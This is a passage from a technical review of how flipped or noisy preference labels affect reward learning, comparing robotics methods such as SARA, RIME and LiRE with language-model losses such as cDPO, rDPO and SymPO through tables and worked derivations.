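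On either reading, the experiment shows that heavy random noise harms policies when the recordings offer little guidance. It is weak evidence about the pen task, which had 100 labels instead of 2,000, mostly competent recordings, and contradictions that may not have been random. If anything, the comparison is evidence against the bottleneck. The four-legged robot's policies got worse as the labels became closer to random, while the pen policies did well with labels that, taken at face value, were less accurate than random ones.

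The missing control would keep the pen recordings, the 100 pairs and the training method fixed and change only the labels. One run would use the script's labels, another would use the human labels reversed, and a third would use random labels. If the script's labels raised the score well above 70.2, label quality would be limiting the policy's score. If all the runs scored about the same, the 60% contradiction rate would have barely affected the policy.

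## How policies change when errors are added to oracle labels

The pen results mixed the effects of the labels, the recordings and the training method. Researchers can isolate the effect of the labels by reversing a chosen share of them and training again with everything else unchanged. Most experiments of this kind train policies online. The most complete offline experiment starts from expert labels instead of oracle labels, so even its unaltered labels contradict the task reward on some pairs.

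### Random flips, offline and online

Rajaram and colleagues ran that offline experiment on six datasets: the medium-replay and medium-expert recordings of the hopper and the walker, and two datasets of a robot arm in a kitchen. The two medium-replay datasets had 500 labelled pairs each, and the others had 100 each. They reversed 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels, left ties unchanged, and trained each method eight times per condition. All the methods except An and colleagues' used IQL to train their policies.

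*RIME* reversed each oracle label with probability ε, as B-Pref's mistake teacher does. It trained policies online to make a two-legged and a four-legged robot walk, and a robot arm press a button and hammer a nail.

| Training, method and task | Labels | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, Preference Transformer | 100 or 500 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 | – | 61.2 |
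| Offline, Preference Transformer without high-loss labels | 100 or 500 | 75.4 | 73.5 | 71.3 | – | 64.4 |
| Offline, An and colleagues' method | 100 or 500 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 55.3 | – | 51.7 |
| Offline, SARA | 100 or 500 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 | – | 70.7 |
| Online, RIME, two-legged walker | 500 | 959 | 909 | 806 | 493 | – |
| Online, RIME, four-legged walker | 2,000 | 678 | 484 | 400 | 117 | – |
| Online, RIME, button | 10,000 | 100 | 99.9 | 92.2 | 38.8 | – |
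| Online, RIME, hammer | 20,000 | 56.0 | 46.5 | 41.2 | 1.8 | – |

The offline figures are normalised scores averaged over the six datasets. For RIME, the walking figures are returns out of 1,000 and the robot-arm figures are success rates in per cent.

The offline percentages include only the errors that the researchers added. If 25% of the expert labels already contradicted the task reward, reversing 20% of the labels at random would raise that share to 35%, and reversing 40% would raise it to 45%.

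The averages also hide some erratic results. On Hopper-medium-replay, Preference Transformer scored 74 with the original labels, 86 with 10% reversed, 50 with 20% and 59 with 40%. Extra errors are unlikely to have improved the labels, so these swings probably reflect which labels were flipped and variation between training runs. Almost all of the fall in the average score of An and colleagues' method at 20% comes from Hopper-medium-expert, where its score dropped from 108 to 29 before recovering to 55 at 40%. On Walker2d-medium-expert, by contrast, all four methods stayed between 108 and 110 until at least 20% of labels were reversed.

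The online scores fall most sharply between 20% and 30%, perhaps partly because errors compound over successive rounds of labelling.

### How SARA uses the preferred segments

SARA had the flattest scores in the offline experiment. It discards the pairing, so no part of its training requires one particular segment to rank above another. It works in five steps:

1. Put every preferred segment in one set and every rejected segment in another. Both segments of a tied pair go into both sets.
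2. Convert each segment into a vector with a transformer.
3. Split each set in half at random, and condense each half into a single vector with a second transformer. This gives two preferred vectors, p₁ and p₂, and two rejected ones, n₁ and n₂.
4. Train both transformers so that vectors from the same set point in similar directions and vectors from different sets point apart. Make a new random split in every pass through the data.
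5. After training, condense all the preferred segments into one fixed vector, z\*.

The loss for p₁ is

$$L(p_1) = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(p_1,p_2)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(p_1,p_2)/\tau}+e^{\cos(p_1,n_1)/\tau}+e^{\cos(p_1,n_2)/\tau}}$$

where τ is 0.1, and the other three vectors have losses of the same form. The reward for a recorded step is then cos(z_t, z\*), where z_t is the vector for the recording up to that step.

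If 20% of the labels are wrong, 80% of the segments in the preferred set still belong there. The second transformer can give less weight to the misplaced segments, which have little in common with the rest. Rajaram and colleagues tested this explanation by applying the same kind of training to individual segments and then fitting a Bradley-Terry reward. With 20% of labels reversed, the score fell from 83 to 64 on Hopper-medium-replay and from 76 to 57 on Walker2d-medium-replay. The score barely changed on the two medium-expert datasets.

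Discarding the pairs also loses information, because a mediocre segment that beat a terrible one is treated the same as an excellent segment in the preferred set. SARA relies on what most preferred segments have in common, so it should offer little protection if most labels on some kind of pair are wrong. The experiment used only random flips, so it did not test that case.

### Stable scores from worsening rewards

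The learned rewards' correlations with the task reward, averaged over the six datasets, fell as Rajaram and colleagues reversed more labels:

| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| Preference Transformer without high-loss labels | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| SARA | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

SARA's correlation fell by a quarter as the label error rate rose from 0% to 20%, but its average policy score barely changed. On Walker2d-medium-expert, Preference Transformer's correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.11 over the same range, and its policies still scored 109. Some of the apparent tolerance to wrong labels therefore comes from the recordings and IQL.

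The evidence that SARA scores higher than the other methods is weaker than the published significance test suggests. Rajaram and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods by size and checks whether the large ones mostly favour the same method. They applied it to 24 results from six datasets at four error rates. SARA won 16 of the 24 comparisons with Preference Transformer, by 5.5 points on average (p = 0.0065), and 18 against each of the other two methods (p < 0.002).

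The test treats the 24 results as independent, but the four results for each dataset share the same recordings and original labels. Averaging each dataset's results over the error rates first leaves six differences per comparison. The same test then gives p-values of about 0.06 against Preference Transformer, 0.03 against the version that drops labels, and 0.06 against An and colleagues' method. The test also measures SARA's overall advantage, including its results with unaltered labels, rather than how well SARA resists errors.

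Each reported score is the highest value that the average over eight runs reached during training. Someone without access to the task reward couldn't know when to stop training, so a policy that got worse late in training would look better in this experiment than in use.

### Dropping and reversing labels by their loss

RIME keeps the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and tries to pick out the wrong labels by their high loss, before the network memorises them.

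Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so a reversed label has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ) and a loss of at least

$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If ρ, the highest loss among correct labels, is 0.1, the model gives every correct answer a probability of at least 90%, and every reversed label has a loss of at least 2.35. RIME estimates ρ from the highest loss among the labels it accepted in the last update. It then adds a margin to the resulting cutoff, which shrinks from three standard deviations of the current losses to one as training goes on. The margin makes RIME less likely to discard correct labels on unfamiliar behaviour, which often have high losses at first.

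At each update, RIME sorts the labels into three groups by their loss. It trains normally on labels below the threshold and reverses those with a loss above 6.9, which means the model gave the label a probability below 0.1%. It leaves out the labels in between, although they can return in a later update.

In an ablation on the two-legged walker with 30% of labels reversed, the starting method returned 431 and full RIME returned 741. RIME still returned 693 when it didn't flip labels it suspected were wrong, so most of the gain didn't depend on that step. Without the lower threshold, it returned only 492. RIME also needs a reward model that is useful from the beginning, so before any labels arrive, it trains the model to predict how novel each state is. Without this pretraining, the return was 457.

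*RIME* also tested a simpler rule called adaptive denoising training, which drops a growing share, up to 30%, of the labels with the highest loss. At an error rate of 30%, this rule raised the success rate on the button task from 22% to 74%, close to RIME's 80%. On the four-legged walker, the return was 295 with the simpler rule and 301 with RIME.

Rajaram and colleagues applied the same rule offline to Preference Transformer (the second row of the first table). The model gained four points when 20% of the labels were flipped and three at 40%, but lost more than three at 10% and one with unaltered labels. A rule that drops 30% of the labels when only 10% are wrong has to drop many correct ones, even if it drops every wrong one. People labelling a real dataset don't know the error rate in advance, so they largely have to guess what share to drop.

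### More labels can hide the effect of errors

In RIME's main comparisons, the researchers doubled the number of labels at error rates of 20% and above, and quadrupled it for the hammer task at 30%. The learning curves therefore understate how much errors reduce performance. The first table uses RIME's separate tests with a fixed number of labels.

At an error rate of 30%, doubling the number of labels raised the two-legged walker's return from 493 to 741 and the four-legged walker's from 117 to 301. It also raised the success rate on the button task from 39% to 80%. On the hammer task, the success rate rose from 2% with 20,000 labels to 59% with 80,000, higher than the 47% RIME reached with 20,000 labels and 10% errors. Under the formula for random flips, close pairs need (0.8/0.4)² = 4 times as many labels when the error rate rises from 10% to 30%. The hammer result fits this, although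 the standard deviations are over 40 percentage points.

RIME also worked with far fewer labels when people provided them. Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels in total to teach a hopper to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted the experts' reward formula for the task, yet the trained hopper did several backflips in a row. With random errors at that rate, 100 labels on close pairs would be only about as informative as four clean ones, so the students' contradictions were probably not random. They may have fallen mainly on pairs where the choice mattered little, or reflected a sensible standard that the formula didn't capture.

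### Errors that follow the content of the clip

Li and colleagues tested RIME on errors that depend on what the clips contain. They trained online from a scripted teacher, with 1,000 labels for the two-legged walker and the cheetah and 4,000 for the four-legged walker. They reversed between 10% and 40% of the labels and ran each condition five times. Their error types differ in which labels they reverse:

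- **Feature magnitude:** pairs in which one robot applies much larger forces at its joints than the other. On the robot-arm tasks, the feature is how far the tip of the arm moves.
- **Similarity:** pairs of similar clips. One version measures the distance between the recorded numbers and another first compresses each clip with a neural network.
- **Margin:** pairs to which the current reward model gives the most similar total rewards.
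- **Hybrid:** pairs with a high combined score for margin and one of the other two features.
- **Language model:** whatever a vision-language model gets wrong when it labels images itself.

The printed formula for feature magnitude doesn't quite match its description. If the forces differ by one unit, the formula gives a flip probability of 2/3 when the more forceful clip comes first and 1/3 when it comes second, but the paper assumes order makes no difference.

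For comparison, Li and colleagues ran PEBBLE, which has no defence against wrong labels and is the method RIME builds on. The figures are final returns.

| Task and error type | Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, random | RIME | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| | PEBBLE | 635 | 584 | 466 | 234 |
| Cheetah, margin | RIME | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| | PEBBLE | 673 | 488 | 322 | 188 |
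| Cheetah, margin and similarity | RIME | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |
| | PEBBLE | 672 | 634 | 514 | 280 |
| Two-legged walker, random | RIME | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| | PEBBLE | 864 | 563 | 535 | 127 |
| Two-legged walker, feature magnitude | RIME | 905 | 723 | 625 | 271 |
| | PEBBLE | 789 | 681 | 209 | 88 |

On the cheetah, RIME did worse than PEBBLE at every error rate when the errors depended on margin or on both margin and similarity. On the walker, it did much better when the errors were tied to joint forces. Those errors fall on pairs with a visible difference, where the reward model can often predict the right answer confidently and the wrong label stands out.

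A filter based on loss can rarely detect margin errors. If the model gives the two segments probabilities of 52% and 48%, the loss is 0.65 for one answer and 0.73 for the other, so RIME keeps the label whether it is right or wrong. The model also has a lot to learn from these pairs. A small margin means only that the current model can't tell the segments apart, and early in training their task rewards may be very different. The simulated teacher reverses every label in this group, so the model has no correct labels from which to learn the difference.

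A filter can then make the problem worse by removing or reversing correct labels. In the earlier example, workers mistake a robot's forward lean for a fall. Once the reward model has learned to penalise leaning, the workers' wrong labels have a low loss and the few correct ones have a high loss. If the model gives the upright robot a 98% probability of being preferred, a correct label for the leaning one has a loss of 3.9, and RIME may drop it. At 99.95%, the loss is 7.6 and RIME reverses the label. PEBBLE would keep the correct label and could still learn from it. This could explain RIME's collapse on the cheetah, but Li and colleagues don't report how many correct labels RIME removed or reversed.

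They conclude that methods without a filter can beat RIME in most settings. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on the cheetah, 63% on the two-legged walker and 56% on the four-legged one. But they compared it with three other methods at once, and if all four were equally good, RIME would miss first place 75% of the time. Over the seven error types that depend on the clips, including the variants of similarity and hybrid errors, PEBBLE had a higher average return than RIME in 18 of 28 cases on the cheetah, but only 8 on the two-legged walker and 4 on the four-legged one.

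RIME's advantage under random errors is also uncertain. At a 30% error rate on the two-legged walker, *RIME* reports scores of 741 for its own method and 431 for PEBBLE. In Li and colleagues' runs with the same number of labels, PEBBLE scored 535 and RIME scored 363.

The teachers also exaggerate some human failings. The margin teacher, for example, mislabels every pair it targets, whereas a person who guessed would be right half the time. For the hybrid of margin and joint forces, Li and colleagues tried several weightings and selected one for each task and error rate. If they selected the most damaging weightings, the results overstate the harm such errors would normally do.

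Labeling errors from a vision-language model are a less artificial test than random errors. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest of three models gave the wrong label 46% of the time, mostly on images that looked alike. The policy trained on its labels had a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for a policy trained on labels with random errors at the same rate. The middle-sized model was wrong only 7% of the time, but its policy did worse than one trained with random errors at that rate, −158 against −22. The researchers ran the two larger models only once each, so only the first comparison is good evidence.

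### Close pairs and ranked lists

One remedy for errors on pairs of similar clips is to leave those pairs out. Li and colleagues tried this on the two-legged walker with similarity errors, training only on the pairs least likely to have a wrong label. When they knew the share of wrong labels, this method consistently beat RIME. The method requires knowing what kind of mistake the annotators make, which can't be determined from an error rate alone.

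*CLARIFY* (2025) applies a similar idea offline, before anyone labels a pair. It represents each segment as a vector and uses the preferences to move clearly different segments apart while keeping ambiguous ones close together. It then sends annotators mainly pairs that are far apart, which should reduce errors and wasted effort. However, annotators then see fewer of the fine distinctions that might separate a good policy from an excellent one.

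Choosing pairs that are easier to compare is mainly meant to reduce labeling errors, and a test with random flips can't measure that benefit. If a script reverses 20% of labels regardless of the pair, the error rate is the same for easy and hard pairs. Measuring the benefit requires human annotators or a script that makes more mistakes when the two clips are similar.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use close comparisons instead of avoiding them. Their method, LiRE, builds a ranked list by inserting one segment at a time. It compares each new segment with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until it finds the right place. Tied segments share a rank. With 100 labels per list, this places about 47 segments and produces over 1,000 ordered or tied pairs.

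A wrong answer can therefore affect many pairs, but correct later answers limit the number. Suppose a segment belongs in the eighth of nine ranks, counting from the lowest, and a wrong answer puts it below the fifth. If the remaining answers are correct, it ends up between the fourth and fifth ranks. It is then wrongly placed below the fifth, sixth and seventh ranks, and no longer ties with the eighth. It is still correctly placed above the lowest four ranks and below the highest.

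Choi and colleagues tested LiRE offline with IQL on simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings chosen so that wrong rewards would not easily produce good policies. They reversed up to 30% of a script's labels and also turned some ties into arbitrary preferences. LiRE's success rate fell less than that of a reward model trained on independent pairs. On the lever-pulling task, LiRE with 30% errors still beat the other model with none. Both used the same formula to turn rewards into choice probabilities, so LiRE's advantage came from its use of ranked lists.

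LiRE performed worse when more pairs were labeled as ties. On one button-pressing task, doubling the script's threshold for a tie removed most of LiRE's advantage over independent pairs. In B-Pref, by contrast, ties helped on a hard walking task. A tie puts two segments at the same rank in LiRE's list, so the list loses their order and every comparison that would have followed from it.

Policies trained on these recordings can also fail often when the labels contain no errors. Across eight tasks with 500 clean labels each, policies succeeded 40% of the time with an ordinary reward model, 75% with LiRE, and 86% with the task reward. The choice of method changed results here more than reversing 40% of the labels changed any average score in Rajaram and colleagues' experiment.

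### No common tolerable error rate

A method's tolerable error rate can be defined simply as the highest tested rate at which it keeps at least 90% of its score with unaltered labels. By the average scores in the first table, that rate is 10% for Preference Transformer and 20% for the version that drops labels. It is 40% for SARA, which barely meets the 90% threshold at that rate and keeps only 78% of its original score on Hopper-medium-replay.

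The same method can also tolerate different error rates on different tasks. RIME tolerates 20% on the button task and 10% on the two-legged walker, but on the four-legged walker it loses 29% of its return at a 10% error rate. The limit also depends on the number of labels, and doubling them for the two-legged walker raises it from 10% to 20%.

Scores in Yang and colleagues' offline test with a four-legged robot also declined gradually, with no error rate at which they dropped sharply. The claim that a 10% error rate badly damages a policy comes from online experiments, and the offline averages don't support it as a general rule. But with many of the offline recordings, poor rewards do little harm to a policy, so policies trained on more varied data wouldn't necessarily tolerate as many errors.

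Policy quality depends on the type of label error as well as the rate. The cheetah agent trained with RIME earned a return of 473 when 30% of labels were reversed at random, but 182 when the same share was reversed on the pairs that its reward model was least able to separate.

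## Loss functions that correct for wrong labels in language-model training

Language models are also often trained offline, on stored comparisons between pairs of answers. Developers often use DPO, in which wrong labels directly affect the policy. The remedies tested on robots mostly drop, reverse or re-rank suspect labels. Several groups working on language models have instead changed the loss function to account for wrong labels without having to identify them.

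### Flipping the labels of a known reward

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons and used it as their oracle, treating its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They used the oracle to label the pairs, at error rates they set between 5% and 50%, and trained the smaller model on these labels with DPO. They then measured the share of new prompts on which the oracle rated the trained model's answer above one from the same model before DPO, so a score of 50% means no improvement.

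Up to a label error rate of 30%, each 10-percentage-point increase in errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still over 50% when 45% of the labels were wrong, but fell below 50% when the labels were random. This fits the earlier calculation for random flips, in which the number of extra labels needed rises steeply as the flip rate nears one half.

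Gao and colleagues added label errors in three ways: flipping labels at random, sampling labels from a Bradley-Terry model, and adding random noise to the oracle's scores. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm. This is surprising because the last two put most of their errors on close pairs, where a wrong choice should matter less. The win rate may miss some of the difference, since it measures how often an answer is better but not by how much. High error rates also require more mistakes on pairs that aren't close. To reach 30% on one of the two tasks, the simulated Bradley-Terry annotator had to misjudge a pair with a reward gap of 3 about 15% of the time.

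Keeping the model closer to its starting point did not help, and sometimes hurt. In offline control, a policy that stays close to the recorded behavior often does well despite bad rewards, but its score is absolute and the recorded behavior may be good. A language model that stays at its starting point scores about 50% on this measure, no matter how good it was.

Dropping pairs with small gaps between their oracle scores helped when label errors came from hesitation or noisy scores, even though the best filters removed over half the data. It didn't help with random flips, which were as common in pairs with wide gaps as in pairs with narrow ones. The filter also relied on the oracle's scores, which aren't available for real human labels.

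### Simulated annotators with added errors

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) added label errors to make simulated annotators behave more like people. They prompted commercial language models in 13 ways to compare answers, then flipped 25% of the labels. For comparison, 16 crowd workers labelled answers to the same 10,000 instructions. Dubois and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of labels and used it to train a language model with PPO. The language model generates new answers during PPO, so only the reward model's training was offline.

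Training on the crowd's labels or the noisy simulated ones led to over-optimisation, in which the learned reward kept rising while the win rate rose and then fell. The win rate did not fall with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. The researchers also tested simulated labels with flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, using the reward model to pick the best of many answers. Picking from more answers eventually made the results worse at 25%, but not at the lower rates. Label errors can thus limit how far a policy can safely be optimised against the learned reward.

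The crowd workers also compared the trained models' answers with those of a reference model from OpenAI.

| Labels used in training | Win rate, human judges |
|---|---|
| None (demonstrations only) | 44% |
| Crowd workers | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% flipped | 43% |

Human judges saw no improvement from the noisy simulated labels, although PPO's score from simulated judges had risen from 37% to 47%. The gap between 50% and 43% can't be attributed to the flipped labels alone, because the pool of 13 annotators also differed from the GPT-4 prompt. The crowd's labels produced the best model even though they varied more than GPT-4's. But the judges came from the same crowd, so this score favours crowd labels, much as scoring by the task reward favours oracle labels in D4RL.

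### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments mostly flip labels in existing datasets. Two common datasets are Anthropic's HH, in which people compared a chatbot's answers, and UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated chatbot answers. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses both, with flip rates up to 40%. Any errors in the original labels come on top of the added ones.

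Three papers report how standard methods score as the flip rate rises. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO trained on flipped labels with DPO trained on the original ones, so a win rate of 50% would mean the flips did no harm. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) tests SimPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. For *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 3B with DPO on 20,000 pairs and had another language model compare the trained model's answers with reference answers.

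| Work | Method and test | Flip rates | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* | DPO, UltraFeedback | 10% to 30% | 45.9 to 34.5 |
| *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* | SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) | 10% to 20% | 26.2 to 24.5 |
| *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* | SimPO, Arena-Hard | 10% to 20% | 20.0 to 18.7 |
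| Nishimori and colleagues | DPO, HH | 0% to 40% | 84.5 to 79.6 |
| Nishimori and colleagues | DPO, UltraFeedback | 0% to 40% | 60.3 to 55.5 |

The opponents and judges differ, so the sizes of the drops are not comparable. The small drops in the last two rows are also hard to interpret, because Nishimori and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers and do not report its score at that stage. If the fine-tuned model already won 78% of comparisons on HH, flipping 40% of the labels removed most of the improvement from DPO, but if it won only 50%, the flips removed little of it.

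### Label smoothing

The three main corrections are easiest to compare on a single pair of answers. Suppose an annotator who makes no labelling errors prefers answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and 20% of the labels are then flipped. As calculated earlier for a pair of segments, 74% of the labels favour A, and the inferred reward gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05.

Write u for the model's current reward gap in favour of whichever answer the label prefers. The ordinary loss is ℓ(u) = log(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Label smoothing, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trace to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell under the name conservative DPO (cDPO), mixes in the loss for the opposite label:

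$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-u) = \ell(u) + \varepsilon u$$

At ε = 0.2, training counts every label as 80% for the preferred response and 20% for the other. If a pair has only one label, the loss is lowest when the gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, whereas the ordinary loss would keep widening the gap. This reduces the pressure on the network to memorise wrong labels.

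Smoothing guards against memorisation, but over many labels it moves the answer further from the truth, because the labels already contain one round of flips and the loss in effect adds another. The 74% becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 64%, and the gap shrinks again, to 0.59.

### Subtracting the expected effect of flips

Robust DPO (rDPO), from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the loss for the opposite label and rescales the result:

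$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(u) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,u$$

At ε = 0.2 this is ℓ(u) − u/3. Where smoothing penalises wide gaps, rDPO rewards them, by just enough to undo the shrinkage.

Suppose the model already has the correct gap of 2.20. The ordinary loss is 0.105 for a label favouring A and 2.303 for one favouring B, while the rDPO losses are −0.627 and 3.035. If the annotator meant A, the recorded label is A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the expected rDPO loss is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, the same as the ordinary loss on the correct label. The two also match if the annotator meant B, so on average the flips have no effect, and with enough labels the model recovers the gap of 2.20.

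The correction increases variance. In this example the two possible losses lie 3.66 apart instead of 2.20, so the standard deviation rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), or 1.67. At a flip rate of 0.4 the factor would be 5. The loss for a single label also has no minimum, because the term −u/3 keeps falling as the gap widens. Training therefore pushes a network that can memorise its labels even harder to fit them all, including the wrong ones.

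rDPO also requires the flip rate as an input. If no labels were flipped and 74% of annotators preferred A, rDPO with ε = 0.2 would still infer that 90% did, and would double the gap. If 90% preferred A, again with no flips, it would infer (0.9 − 0.2)/0.6 = 117%. No gap can produce a probability above 100%, so training would push the gap up without limit. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a test with a flip level of 0.6. When the flip rate is above one half, most labels on a clear pair are wrong, and correcting for them requires knowing that the rate is that high.

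Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested both corrections on a language model that completes film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, as the true reward and flipped 40% of the labels. They also trained a reward model with each loss and then ran PPO against it.

| Training | No flips, ordinary loss | Flips, ordinary loss | Flips, smoothing | Flips, unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
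| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The unbiased loss did best in both cases, while smoothing helped the reward model but hurt DPO. The conditions suited rDPO because the researchers knew the exact flip rate and had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports weaker results on a safety dataset with up to 30% of labels flipped. cDPO and rDPO both slowed the decline in performance, but performance still dropped noticeably at the higher flip rates.

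### Losses that cancel random flips

Nishimori and colleagues wanted a correction that works without the flip rate. Their method, symmetric preference optimisation (SymPO), replaces the logistic loss in DPO with one whose values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant:

$$\ell(u) + \ell(-u) = K$$

One example is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(u) = 1/(1 + eᵘ), where K is 1. The expected loss after flips is then

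$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon\,\big[K-\ell(u)\big] = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon K$$

With the sigmoid loss, random label flips multiply the expected loss by a positive number and add a constant, as long as the flip rate ε is below one half. Neither change affects which model has the lowest loss, so training doesn't require knowing ε. For the pair above, with a gap of 2.20, the sigmoid loss is 0.1 for a label favouring A and 0.9 for one favouring B. If the annotator meant A and ε is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, which equals 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2. The logistic loss lacks this property because the sum of its two values changes with the gap, from 1.39 at a gap of zero to 2.41 at a gap of 2.20, so flips penalise models with wide gaps.

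The losses also differ in how strongly each label pushes the gap. The figures below are the slopes of each loss when the model has the correct gap of 2.20 and ε is 0.2. A negative push moves the gap against the label.

| Loss | Push from a label for A | Push from a label for B | Average push | Gap after many labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.16 towards B | 1.05 |
| cDPO | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.26 towards B | 0.59 |
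| rDPO | 0.43 | 1.23 | none | 2.20 |
| Sigmoid (SymPO) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.04 towards A | no limit |

With the sigmoid loss, a label that contradicts the model has no more influence than one that agrees with it. If the model scores A above B by 5, a label for B has a gradient weight of only 0.007, compared with 0.993 under ordinary DPO. Labels that contradict a confident model therefore have little effect on training, which protects against memorising wrong labels. However, a model that is confidently wrong also learns little from correct labels, a weakness shared by loss-based filters.

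### What SymPO's guarantee requires

Nishimori and colleagues prove that SymPO yields a policy with a higher average true reward than the one it started from. A symmetric loss leads to a learned reward that ranks every pair of answers correctly, so a policy that shifts probability towards answers with a higher learned reward also shifts it towards answers with a higher true reward.

The proof assumes that the data is unlimited and covers every possible pair, that annotators who make no slips favour the better answer more often than not, and that errors don't depend on the pair. It guarantees some improvement but doesn't establish how much.

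Ordinary DPO meets the same standard under random flips. Any flip rate below one half leaves most labels for every pair correct, and the theorem about correct ordering also covers DPO's logistic loss. The advantage of a symmetric loss must therefore come from cases where labels are few or the network can't fit every pair.

Nishimori and colleagues also allow the error rate to depend on whether the first or second answer is better, and argue that this is equivalent to one average rate. If the answers are shown in random order, this holds for an annotator who favours the first position, but it fails if the order depends on the content. Suppose B always comes first, and the annotator never errs when the first answer is better but errs 45% of the time when the second is. On the pair above, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 50.5% of labels then favour B, so a model trained with a symmetric loss learns to rank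 B above A.

When errors depend on the pair, both newer corrections can make the result worse. If a shared misreading reverses 70% of the labels on pairs like this one, only 34% favour A. Ordinary DPO would then give a gap of −0.66, and rDPO with ε set to 0.2 would give −1.19. The sigmoid loss would push the gap towards B without limit. Nishimori and colleagues list such errors as a limitation of their analysis. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss for them and tests it on simulated errors. A randomly initialised model assigns each pair a flip probability based on the pair's features, and the researchers reverse the labels of pairs above a threshold, so the errors depend on content but not in the way a person's would.

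### How SymPO performed

The first test used pictures of handwritten digits, with each picture's reward equal to its digit. Labels for 10,000 pairs followed the Bradley-Terry model before some were flipped. The figures are the share of new pairs in which a reward model picked the larger digit.

| Loss | 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
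| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |

The last three losses are symmetric. The ramp loss is a straight slope with flat ends, and the unhinged loss is a straight line with no flat ends. The unhinged loss did much worse than the logistic loss on unflipped labels, so symmetry alone doesn't make a good loss. With unlimited labels, the logistic loss would have kept the right order, so its steep fall probably comes from memorisation, as the network went through the same 10,000 labels a hundred times.

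The gains on language models were smaller. The win rates below come from the same experiment as the DPO figures given earlier.

| Loss | HH, 0% flipped | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
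| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

At a 40% flip rate, the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 2.5 points on HH and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. Nishimori and colleagues report averages over ten rounds of generating answers, so their significance tests don't appear to account for random variation between training runs.

The rDPO scores may not be a fair test of that method, because the loss formula in the paper's appendix has a sign error that may also be in the code. The formula has a minus sign where a plus belongs, so it adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it. This turns rDPO into label smoothing multiplied by a constant. The appendix also swaps the weights for cDPO, but that must be a misprint, because with no flipped labels the swapped weights would train the model towards the rejected answers, which is inconsistent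 with cDPO's score of 84.3. The scores don't show whether the rDPO error was in the code.

### Gains on unaltered human labels

Most of these gains come from labels that researchers flipped at random. Two of the comparisons used human labels as collected, both from HH.

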